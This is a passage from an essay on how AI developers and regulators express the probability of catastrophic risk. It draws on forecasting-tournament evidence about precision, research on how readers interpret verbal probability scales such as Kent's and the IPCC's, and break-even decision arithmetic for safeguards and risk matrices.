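Education, numeracy, and scores on tests of abstract reasoning and thinking style made no detectable difference once the model accounted for accuracy. An AI company could get useful probabilities without filling its risk team with mathematicians, but it would need to train people and give them many questions with answers they could learn from. Such questions are much harder to find when the subject is catastrophe.

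Writing finer numbers does not in itself show skill. About half of all the forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five. People who avoided multiples of ten could not use significantly more bins than others. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites work by Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters tended to use single percentage points while typical forecasters preferred tens. Superforecasters presumably write "37 percent" because they have thought about the difference between 37 and 40, but anyone can write such a number without having thought about it.

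Economic forecasts also suggest that rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters* (Clements, 2021) found that more than half of the probabilities US professional forecasters gave for an economic decline in the current quarter were multiples of 10%. Forecasters who rounded more were less accurate, but when Clements simulated the effect of rounding on otherwise efficient forecasters, it explained little of the gap. Worse forecasters may simply round more. This small effect fits the formula above, since rounding to the nearest ten percentage points raises a calibrated forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.0008 on average.

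### Why the lowest bin is different

The bottom bin of the seven-bin scale runs from 0 to 14 percent, and every forecast in it is rounded to about 7 percent. A tier like "very low" almost certainly belongs in this bin, so its results are the study's most relevant evidence for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

For all forecasters, rounding improved the median score in this bin by 0.5 percent and worsened the mean by 3.4 percent. For superforecasters, it worsened the median by 32.2 percent and the mean by 85.8 percent.

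Friedman and colleagues also used a logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened and so penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On this score, rounding improved the results of forecasters as a whole by 7.5 percent at the median, but superforecasters' results still worsened by 55 percent.

The ordinary forecasters probably gained from rounding because they were overconfident. Suppose people say "1 percent" about events that happen 5 percent of the time. Their expected Brier penalty for the mistake is (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. Rounding their forecasts to 7 percent reduces the penalty to (0.05 − 0.07)² = 0.0004. Rounding from 1 percent to 7 percent helps whenever the true frequency is above 4 percent, the halfway point.

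Superforecasters' low probabilities were evidently closer to the truth, so rounding them discarded information. But the size of their percentage losses partly reflects how small their scores were before rounding. Misstating a chance of p as q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, whatever that score was. If the true chance is 50 percent, forecasting 45 percent adds 0.0025 to an expected score of 0.25, an increase of 1 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent, forecasting 7 percent also adds 0.0025, but this raises the expected score from 0.0196 to 0.0221, or by 13 percent. If the true chance is one in 1,000, forecasting 7 percent makes the expected score nearly six times as large.

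An example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how forecasts within the lowest bin can differ in useful ways. One of 100 cardinals at a conclave will become pope. A well-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the others. The average Brier score is 0.0085, better than the 0.0099 for giving everyone 1 percent. The seven-bin scale rounds every cardinal's probability to 7 percent, which worsens the score to 0.0135 and makes the probabilities add up to 700 percent, although only one cardinal can become pope.

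Before the final study appeared, Friedman made a stronger claim about low probabilities. *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, published by the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities, quotes him as saying that forecasters "achieved their highest returns to precision when describing very small probabilities", and that they could reliably distinguish 5 percent from 2 percent. The published results support this for superforecasters but slightly favor the opposite conclusion for typical forecasters.

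How much accuracy a company loses by calling a risk "very low" therefore depends partly on whether its risk assessors resemble superforecasters or ordinary forecasters. If they resemble ordinary forecasters, their precise figures could be slightly less accurate than the midpoint of a tier. Superforecasters earned their title through their scores on many questions. Nobody can build a similar record on AI catastrophes, because the aim is to prevent them all.

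### From 2 percent to one in 10,000

Even the superforecasters' results don't show that anyone can distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, because the tournament had few questions suitable for testing this. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that IARPA selected questions about events that experts had given a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. IARPA avoided questions like whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war tomorrow, because nearly everyone would get them right.

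Many of the forecasts near zero were thus probably about events that had looked possible at first and then became less likely as the deadline approached. Friedman and colleagues checked whether such easy forecasts explained their findings by separating out 109,240 forecasts that were within five percentage points of certainty and made in a question's last two weeks. The remaining forecasts still generally showed returns to precision. This is good evidence that the main result doesn't depend on near-certain, last-minute forecasts, but it is not much evidence about events that were extremely unlikely from the start.

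The forecasts were also short-term, made on average 76 days before the question closed, whereas AI risk assessments often concern several years. There is some evidence of skill over longer periods. *Long range subjective probability* examines 5-, 10- and 25-year judgments made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise gave no advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the relationship between short- and medium-run accuracy as an open question, which forecasts resolving by 2030 should help answer.

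Two other limits seem less serious. The participants were volunteers, so they may not represent professional analysts, although professionals usually have more training and practice. The participants also gave numbers, which Friedman and colleagues rounded afterwards, and people who had to choose a phrase might have thought about the questions differently. But a study that assigned some people to use words would be hard to score, since "high confidence" might mean 70 percent to one person and 90 percent to another.

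The evidence applies best to questions that resemble those in the tournament. An AI developer might ask whether its next model will cross a capability threshold by March, or whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within a month. These questions have clear answers and resolve soon, and their initial probabilities may well fall between 10 and 90 percent. Trained staff could probably give the developer more information with numbers than with "possible" or "likely".

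The chance that a model has already crossed a threshold, such as the one OpenAI faced with Astra, is a slightly different case because it concerns the present. Friedman and colleagues expect that people can estimate present facts at least as precisely as future events, but had no data to test this.

For a catastrophe, the main difficulty is the number of cases needed to test a forecast. Suppose that a type of AI deployment causes a disaster with probability one in 1,000. The expected number of disasters in 3,000 independent and comparable deployments is then three. If the probability is one in 10,000, the expected number is 0.3. Even with this many cases, luck could mislead an observer. There is a 5 percent chance of seeing no disasters at the higher rate, and a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one at the lower rate.

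If each of the tournament's 380 questions had concerned an independent event with a one-in-1,000 chance, there would have been a 68 percent chance that none of the events happened. With a one-in-10,000 chance, that figure would have been 96 percent. In both cases the most likely outcome would have been no events, so forecasters who were right would usually have looked no better than those who were wrong by a factor of ten. The tournament's 888,328 forecasts wouldn't have helped much, because they covered only 380 outcomes.

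Weather forecasters face this problem despite having far more data. *Radar Maxima* (2025) describes a system for forecasting heavy rain that was trained on 13 years of data and tested on all of 2024. Although 2024 included some heavy rain, it provided limited evidence for rain above 5 millimeters an hour, and the results for heavier rain were even less statistically significant.

Average forecasting scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* considers a set of 100 questions, half about events with a 50 percent chance and half about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the others gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does moderately better than chance on the 50 percent questions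 gets a better score, about 0.10. Choosing advisers on catastrophic risk by their average Brier scores could therefore easily favor the one who is worse at predicting rare events.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to proportional errors than the Brier score. If the true chance is one in 1,000, stating one in 10,000 worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 18 percent but the expected Brier score by less than 0.1 percent. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated events with probabilities from one in 100 down to one in a million and found that several standard measures broke down as events became rarer, while a new family of measures designed for rare events remained stable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another set of scores for the chance that a language model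 produces a specific harmful output, which may be as low as one in a billion. Better scores make more efficient use of the available cases but can't make up for a lack of them.

The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb has long criticized the use of forecasting tournaments for extreme risks. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues argue that expert judgment fails to reflect such risks and that tournaments are incompatible with the methods for assessing them. One of those methods is extreme value theory, which uses the largest events on record to estimate the chance of even larger ones.

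Tetlock and colleagues mostly agree about the tournament's limits. They expect the benefits of their training and selection methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and they say that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle extreme risks. But they point out that people can't take precautions against every disaster someone can imagine. Choosing which ones deserve a costly response requires a judgment about probability, even if nobody states it.

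Both points seem right. The tournament does not support a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.03 percent rather than 0.3 percent. But someone who calls the risk "very low" has no more evidence, and the vague wording only makes that harder to notice.

### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, which makes it easier to build a record of scored forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. If precision improves AI forecasts about as much as it improves superforecasters' forecasts, rounding AI forecasts into a few tiers would lose a good deal of information.

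That system's lowest probabilities might be fragile because they depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Its developers push forecasts away from 50 percent to correct for language models' tendency to hedge. In one version they multiply the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by about 1.73, which turns a forecast of 20 percent into 8 percent and a forecast of 5 percent into 0.6 percent. An adjustment that works well on ordinary questions can thus change a small probability by a factor of eight, and average scores would be almost the same whether that change was right or wrong.

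The choice of score also affects what AI forecasters learn. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five copies of the same language model to predict news events 7 to 90 days ahead. They rewarded each copy with a different scoring rule, although reporting one's true belief is the best strategy under all five. Average calibration error ranged from 4.3 percentage points for the copy trained on the logarithmic score to 9.5 points for the copy whose rule put most weight on errors near 50 percent. The main comparison used only one training run for each rule, so some of the difference could be chance.

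Turtel and colleagues did not test rounding. They scored every forecast below one in 1,000 as exactly one in 1,000, so a model could not improve its score by forecasting one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000.

Larger sets of questions might not solve the problem either, because the recorded answers contain mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites error rates of 1 to 5 percent for one automated method of deciding whether events happened. If 1 percent of the answers were wrong in a set of 3,000 questions about one-in-1,000 events, the records would show about 30 events that never happened alongside the three that did.

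## How people read probability words and numbers

In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, reviewed a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The reviewers agreed that the chance of success was about 30 percent, but in their report they called it "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had thought other people would take the phrase to mean "not too good". President Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable. He approved the invasion, and Castro's forces defeated it at the Bay of Pigs within three days. Friedman and colleagues tell this story in their study of forecasting precision.

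Rounding experiments can't measure this kind of loss, because they assume that readers know which numbers a word stands for. Gray and Kennedy attached different numbers to the same phrase, so Kennedy would have misread even a perfect estimate put in those words.

The document, which appears in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, also made it easy for a busy reader to confuse two judgments. The Joint Chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the plan's initial military success. "A fair chance" referred to its ultimate success, which they thought would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. A percentage for each would have kept the two judgments distinct. Kennedy might still have gone ahead even if he had seen the 30 percent figure.

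### Sherman Kent's odds table

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the CIA office that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

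Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but soon decided that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds and chose five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" was the middle level. "Probably not" meant about 30 percent, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7 percent, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases like "serious possibility".

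The scale had no phrase for 15 percent or for anything between 2 percent and impossibility. These gaps may not have mattered much for judgments about Soviet intentions, but they would have left no way to express a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected to the whole project. One accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". They also argued that many readers would miss a carefully defined meaning anyway, and Kent admitted this. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey from the same period that found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. In its introduction to a later edition of Kent's essay, the CIA wrote that his efforts "did not prevail".

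### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, later adopted a seven-phrase scale much like Kent's. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90 percent, and "very unlikely" means one below 10 percent. The panel's reports include a table of these definitions, so researchers could test whether the table is enough to make readers understand the phrases as defined.

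In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the scientists meant and the lowest and highest values the scientists might have had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official numerical range printed beside each probability phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

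When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very likely" was 86 percent, fairly close to the official meaning. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, more than three times the official maximum. Printing a range beside the phrase moved these medians to 90 and 17 percent and reduced the share of readings outside the official ranges from 53 to 41 percent. Access to the table alone helped much less.

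People thus made much larger errors at the low end of the scale, where judgments about AI catastrophe belong. Negative wording may be part of the reason. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Never Say "Not"* (2011) and found that negative wording made people's judgments worse. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences was a double negative, about heat waves *not* becoming more frequent, and some volunteers may have misread it. Someone who answered 5 percent for the other two sentences and 41 percent for this one would average 17 percent. Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" also contains a double negative, so readers may find it harder to interpret than "very low".

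The experiment's comparison between formats was not fully random, because the researchers assigned the first 79 volunteers only to the two groups without numbers in the text. But a much larger survey, described in Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, confirmed the main result. It covered 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses, and in every sample people read the phrases as closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people read "very unlikely" as 41 percent on average.

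Half of the people in this larger survey had a link to the table, and the other half saw the ranges in the text. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 27 percent of readings matched the official meaning in the group with the link, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw the ranges. People with the link opened the table only about one time in eight. If a developer defines "low" in an appendix, most readers probably won't look it up.

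Printed ranges also made readings more alike across languages. *Lost in translation* compared the British and Chinese public and found that Chinese readings of the panel's phrases were much further from the official meanings and varied more from person to person. Regulators in several countries may read the same AI risk report, some of them in translation, so they could easily interpret it differently, apart from any disagreement about the risk itself.

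### Definitions that match ordinary use

A publisher could also change the definitions to fit the way people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, examined what Americans in the international survey meant by four common phrases, and set each boundary at the point where the next phrase became a better fit. The table shows one of the two scales they produced beside three official scales.

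| Scale | "Very unlikely" | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Below 10% | Below 33% | Above 66% | Above 90% |
| US National Intelligence Council | 5–20% | 20–45% | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| UK Defence Intelligence | Below 10% ("highly unlikely") | 15–20% | 55–70% | 75–85% |
| Ordinary use in the American sample | 0–15% | 15–40% | 40–75% | 75–100% |

American and British intelligence services define every probability phrase differently. An American analyst can call a 40 percent chance "unlikely" under the American rules, but a British reader applying the British rules will take the word to mean at most 20 percent.

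Ho and colleagues then checked their definitions against the answers of British and Australian readers. Between 40 and 50 percent of the readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26 percent for the IPCC's ranges, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table. Some of this gain comes from using wider ranges, since 0 to 15 percent includes more answers than 0 to 10 percent.

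This approach makes sense for climate projections but works poorly for catastrophes. In ordinary use, "very unlikely" covers everything up to about 15 percent, so a scale based on that usage would put a one-in-seven chance of disaster in the same tier as a one-in-a-million chance. Any useful scale for AI catastrophe therefore has to give words much narrower meanings than people are used to, which makes it more important to print the numbers beside them.

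### Words, numbers or both

Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports. The official numerical range for each probability phrase appeared in brackets, in a table behind a link, in a pop-up box when the mouse passed over the phrase, or not at all. The ranges people gave for the phrases overlapped with the official ones by an average of 66 percent with brackets and 32 percent with no numbers. Neither the link nor the pop-up box made a substantial difference. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the box.

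The overlap measure penalizes precise readers. If the official range for "even chance" is 40 to 60 percent, someone who answers 45 to 55 percent scores only 50 percent, although the whole answer lies within the range. Mandel and Irwin corrected for this in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*. The correction raised overlap for every format but did not change the effect of the format.

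Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether probability words are needed alongside numbers, using 1,202 people and NATO's five-level scale. Participants read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die. The forecast called this outcome "likely", gave it a "60% – 90%" chance, or used both. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone, and people who saw numbers distinguished better between high and low probabilities. Adding words to the numbers brought no benefit.

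For small probabilities, adding words to the numbers may even make people's estimates less accurate. In a study by Knapp and colleagues, cited by Mandel and Irwin, people overestimated the risks of side effects from a cancer treatment when they saw only a figure such as "up to 1 in 10", but overestimated them far more when the figure came with a word like "common".

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviewed research on the IPCC's scale and similar ones, and found that all of it criticized using probability words without numbers. Organizations still use them this way. This may be partly because people generally prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers, which Mandel and Irwin call a preference paradox.

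### Severity and persuasion

People may read the same probability word differently when the outcome is worse. Wintle and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which context, including the severity of a hazard, affected how people interpreted vague probabilities. Readers may therefore assign different numbers to a "low" chance of infection and a "low" chance of death.

It is less clear whether severity would raise or lower the probability that readers infer from an AI verdict. Budescu and colleagues cite Patt and Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently depending on severity. Patt and Schrag suspected that this would lead the public to underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. In the 2009 experiment, people gave "likely" a higher number when it described extreme temperatures than when it described a four-meter rise in sea level. The researchers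 thought this was because "extreme" is vague, but they acknowledged that severity could have played a part. Someone reading about an AI catastrophe might raise the number because the outcome is frightening, or lower it because they suspect the author chose a strong word to match the stakes. A developer can't assume that readers will interpret "low" the same way for a catastrophe as for a data leak.

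Writers can also exploit vagueness. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people passed on numerical estimates to others. In one, academic researchers told government policymakers about the size of effects in economics papers. People with an incentive to persuade used words strategically. A company whose staff put a risk at 2 percent would be lying if it published "0.1 percent", but it could defend "low" whether the staff estimate was 2 percent or 0.1 percent.

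An author's credibility may also depend on whether they state a probability in words or numbers. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which forecasters who gave a low probability and turned out to be wrong kept more credibility if they had used a number, while those who turned out to be right were more credible if they had used words. Most forecasts of low catastrophic risk will appear to be right because the catastrophe usually won't happen, so developers may gain credibility by avoiding numbers. Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, so a reader might remember "very low" mainly as advice not to worry.

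### The illusion of rigor

Many people in intelligence avoid percentages because they fear readers will trust the numbers too much. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, US intelligence agencies wrote that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Anthropic publishes a "risk report" instead of a "safety case" for a similar reason. If the worry is justified, numbers should make decision makers more willing to take risks, or less interested in gathering more information first.

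In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and on a larger group of people recruited online. The main group of 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a program to help local forces fight insurgents. In the rescue scenario, the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others, chosen at random, read "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the mission and for waiting for more information.

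Numbers made the online participants more cautious, reducing their average support for action by 0.45 points. In the main group of officials, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version, making nine in all. These officials showed a clear effect only on the neutral version of the hostage rescue, where support fell by 0.92 points, and one such result out of nine could also be chance. But when a second group of 199 officials read only that version, their support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The effect on this scenario therefore looks real, but the evidence that it extends to other decisions comes mostly from the online group.

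The study does not settle why people who saw numbers were more cautious. They may have understood the odds better. Readers can multiply 65 percent by 80 percent to get a 52 percent chance of getting the hostages out alive, but they can't multiply "likely" by "very likely". The study also raises the possibility that people are biased against acting on numerical judgments.

A third explanation is that people who saw numbers may have been less supportive because the numbers made the mission look worse than the words did. The researchers turned each phrase into a number near the middle of its bin on a seven-level scale. According to an earlier estimate they cite, people typically read "likely" as 69 percent and "very likely" as 85 percent, which would put the chance of a successful rescue at about 59 percent. The same estimate gives 16 percent for "unlikely", the phrase used for the risk of harming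 civilians, but the study's rule turns it into about 35 percent. This difference could also have hidden some illusion of rigor, if people trusted the numbers more but found the plan they described less attractive.

All participants in the rescue scenario also read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Numbers might mislead more without such a warning. The scenario's main probabilities were between 50 and 80 percent, and a figure like "0.01 percent" might look much more like a measurement.

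A second experiment gave some support to the skeptics. The main group of officials and another online group estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in numbers had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who chose among seven phrases. They were overconfident, and their answers averaged 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those using phrases. The least accurate people accounted for most of the difference, and the gap among the more accurate half was not statistically significant.

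To compare the formats fairly, the researchers converted the numerical answers to the same seven levels as the phrases. This removed any accuracy people gained by being more precise, so the experiment mainly shows that numbers can encourage extreme answers. That would be a serious problem for a risk team with no practice. The forecasting tournament's short training course shows that practice can help, at least for ordinary questions.

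### Designing a published scale

The clearest lesson from the IPCC experiments for an AI developer or regulator is to print the number beside a probability word every time the word appears. Budescu recommends ranges that cover the whole scale without overlapping, and would let writers narrow a range when the evidence is good enough. If "likely" normally means 60 to 85 percent, they could write "likely (65–75%)". In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, with a typical width of 11 percentage points for "very likely" instead of 23.

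The event needs a definition printed with it as well, since "catastrophic" can mean anything from 51 deaths to a global disaster.

When a report puts "60–90%" after "likely", readers can't tell whether the range expresses the author's uncertainty or just defines the word. Mandel and Irwin point out that a range published without the word could refer unambiguously to the author's uncertainty. The ambiguity matters more for rare events, because the author's estimate may be much narrower than a tier that runs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

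A scale for catastrophic risk would need to cover probabilities far below the ranges in these experiments, where even the narrowest tiers were about five percentage points wide. People may find "1 in 100,000" hard to tell apart from "1 in 10,000", or may treat both as zero. A developer could test this before publishing by showing draft verdicts to a few hundred readers and asking what probability they think each one means.

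## When a finer probability changes a decision

A doctor who suspects tuberculosis has to decide whether to start treatment before the diagnosis is certain. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) cites an estimate that the benefit of treatment is about 36 times its harm. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the probability of tuberculosis is above 1/(1 + 36), or about 2.7 percent. A test that moves the doctor's estimate from 20 to 30 percent does not change the decision, but one that moves it from 4 to 1 percent spares the patient the drugs.

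Refining a probability estimate matters to a decision only if it can move the estimate across a threshold where the best action changes. Doctors apply this rule to tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says tests are "only useful if the result is likely to influence patient management". Brier scores don't depend on where that threshold lies, so a forecaster's score can improve a lot without helping a particular decision maker.

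### The break-even probability

Suppose that a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Someone who skips the precaution has an expected loss of pL. Someone who buys it pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. Buying is better when prL is greater than C, or

p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it would avert if the event would otherwise happen. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar fraction for preventive drugs, in which the harm from side effects takes the place of the cost.

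Weather forecasters use a simpler version in which the precaution prevents the whole loss. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to the flock, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the break-even probability is 60/600, or 10 percent. The boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is higher than that.

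An AI safeguard that costs $100 million and removes 90 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion loss would avert $900 billion of expected harm if the loss were otherwise certain. It therefore breaks even if the probability of the loss without it is about 1 in 9,000.

| Probability of the loss without the safeguard | Expected harm averted | Net gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $0.9 million | −$99.1 million |
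| 1 in 100,000 | $9 million | −$91 million |
| 1 in 9,000 | $100 million | 0 |
| 0.10 percent (1 in 1,000) | $900 million | $800 million |
| 0.12 percent | $1.08 billion | $980 million |
| 1 in 100 | $9 billion | $8.9 billion |

Someone who knows only that the risk is in a tier from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 can't tell whether to buy the safeguard. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, skipping it forgoes $800 million, and if it is 1 in 100,000, buying it wastes $91 million. Reasonable ways of turning the tier into a single number lead to opposite decisions. The middle of the tier on a scale of powers of ten is 1 in 10,000, which is just too low to justify buying. But if the probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the tier on that scale, its average is about 1 in 920, which easily justifies buying. By contrast, the difference between 0.10 and 0.12 percent doesn't change the decision,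 because the safeguard is worth far more than it costs at both.

The net gain from buying a safeguard is C(p/p* − 1), where C is its price and p* is the break-even probability. The gain therefore depends on the ratio of the probability to the break-even point, not the difference in percentage points. Wrongly skipping a safeguard can also be a larger mistake than wrongly buying one. Buying a useless safeguard loses at most its price, but skipping one when the risk is nine times the break-even level forgoes a net gain of eight times its price.

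Near the break-even point, a small difference in probability can change the decision, but a wrong choice costs relatively little. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.11 percent, and the choice would depend on whether the risk was 0.10 or 0.12 percent. Choosing wrongly between them would cost at most $100 million, a tenth of the safeguard's price.

The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how much a better estimate is worth. Suppose a developer deciding whether to buy the $100 million safeguard thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so the developer should buy the safeguard, for an expected net gain of $354.5 million. If research could first establish which probability was right, the developer would buy only in the riskier case, and the expected net gain would rise to $400 million.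 The research is therefore worth up to $45.5 million. A study that could only distinguish 0.10 from 0.12 percent would be worth nothing for this decision, because the developer should buy the safeguard at either probability.

The safeguard's effectiveness is also uncertain. If it removed 45 percent of the risk instead of 90, the break-even probability would double to 1 in 4,500. The break-even probability also depends on values. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that nobody can describe a risk fully without knowing how much the decision maker wants to avoid the outcome. A government that counted each dollar lost in a catastrophe as three ordinary dollars would have a break-even probability of 1 in 27,000. When the break-even probability is this uncertain, arguing about the second digit of the risk estimate is of little use.

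The formula assumes that acting on one warning doesn't weaken the response to the next. Roulston and Smith modeled people who comply less when false alarms are common, and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then be far above the break-even probability. In their simplest version, the best threshold is about 58 percent even when the precaution costs almost nothing compared with the loss. That version assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common, which is unrealistic for disasters. Still, a safety team that keeps halting work over one-in-9,000 risks might well find that people comply less. Roulston and Smith would have forecasters publish the probability and let whoever has to act choose the threshold.

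### Adding and multiplying risks

A single release is rarely the whole decision. If each release of an AI model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 releases is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent.

If each of 20 releases independently has a 0.05 percent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 1 percent. At 0.5 percent per release, it is 9.5 percent. A "low" tier that covers everything below 1 percent includes both per-release risks, so nobody can work out the total from the labels. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) report in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that the international standard on risk assessment lists this as a limitation of rating tables, because users can't say how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one. A regulator who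 wanted to cap the total risk, or divide it among developers, would need a numerical probability for each release.

The releases probably aren't independent, since a developer tends to reuse its training methods and safeguards. If one hidden flaw accounted for all the risk, the chance of at least one disaster could stay close to 0.1 percent, although if the flaw caused one disaster, it might cause several. The expected number of disasters in 20 releases is 0.02 either way. A safeguard that a developer buys once and uses for all 20 therefore breaks even at a much lower risk per release. If the $100 million safeguard protected against a separate $1 trillion loss at each release, it would pay for itself at a risk of about 1 in 180,000 per release.

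Multiplying imprecise probabilities makes the result even less precise. Anthropic, for instance, splits misalignment risk into factors and rates them in words. Suppose an assessor rates three factors "low", meaning 1 to 20 percent. Their product could be anywhere from 0.01³, or 1 in a million, to 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. That range is 8,000-fold, compared with 20-fold for each factor, and it includes the safeguard's break-even point.

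The product reaches the extremes only if all three factors are at the same end of the tier. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, but an optimistic assessor may well be optimistic about all three. To guarantee that the product falls within a tenfold range, the assessor would have to estimate each factor to within a range of about 2.2-fold. People who multiply factors to get an estimate therefore need more precise numbers for the factors than for the product.

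Many organizations try to get around this by numbering the levels and multiplying the numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) objects that such numbers show only the order of the levels, so their product has no meaning. For example, suppose likelihood levels 1 to 5 stand for chances from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and severity levels 1 to 5 stand for losses from $1 million to $10 billion, with each level ten times the last. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $100,000. But the first scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second 3 × 3 = 9, so the rarer, larger loss scores much lower. Adding the levels gives 6 for both, because each step up either scale multiplies the expected loss by ten.

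### Risk matrices

These scores usually appear in a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood along one side, levels of severity along the other, and a color or rating in each cell. The EU's Code of Practice accepts this kind of grid as a risk estimate. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

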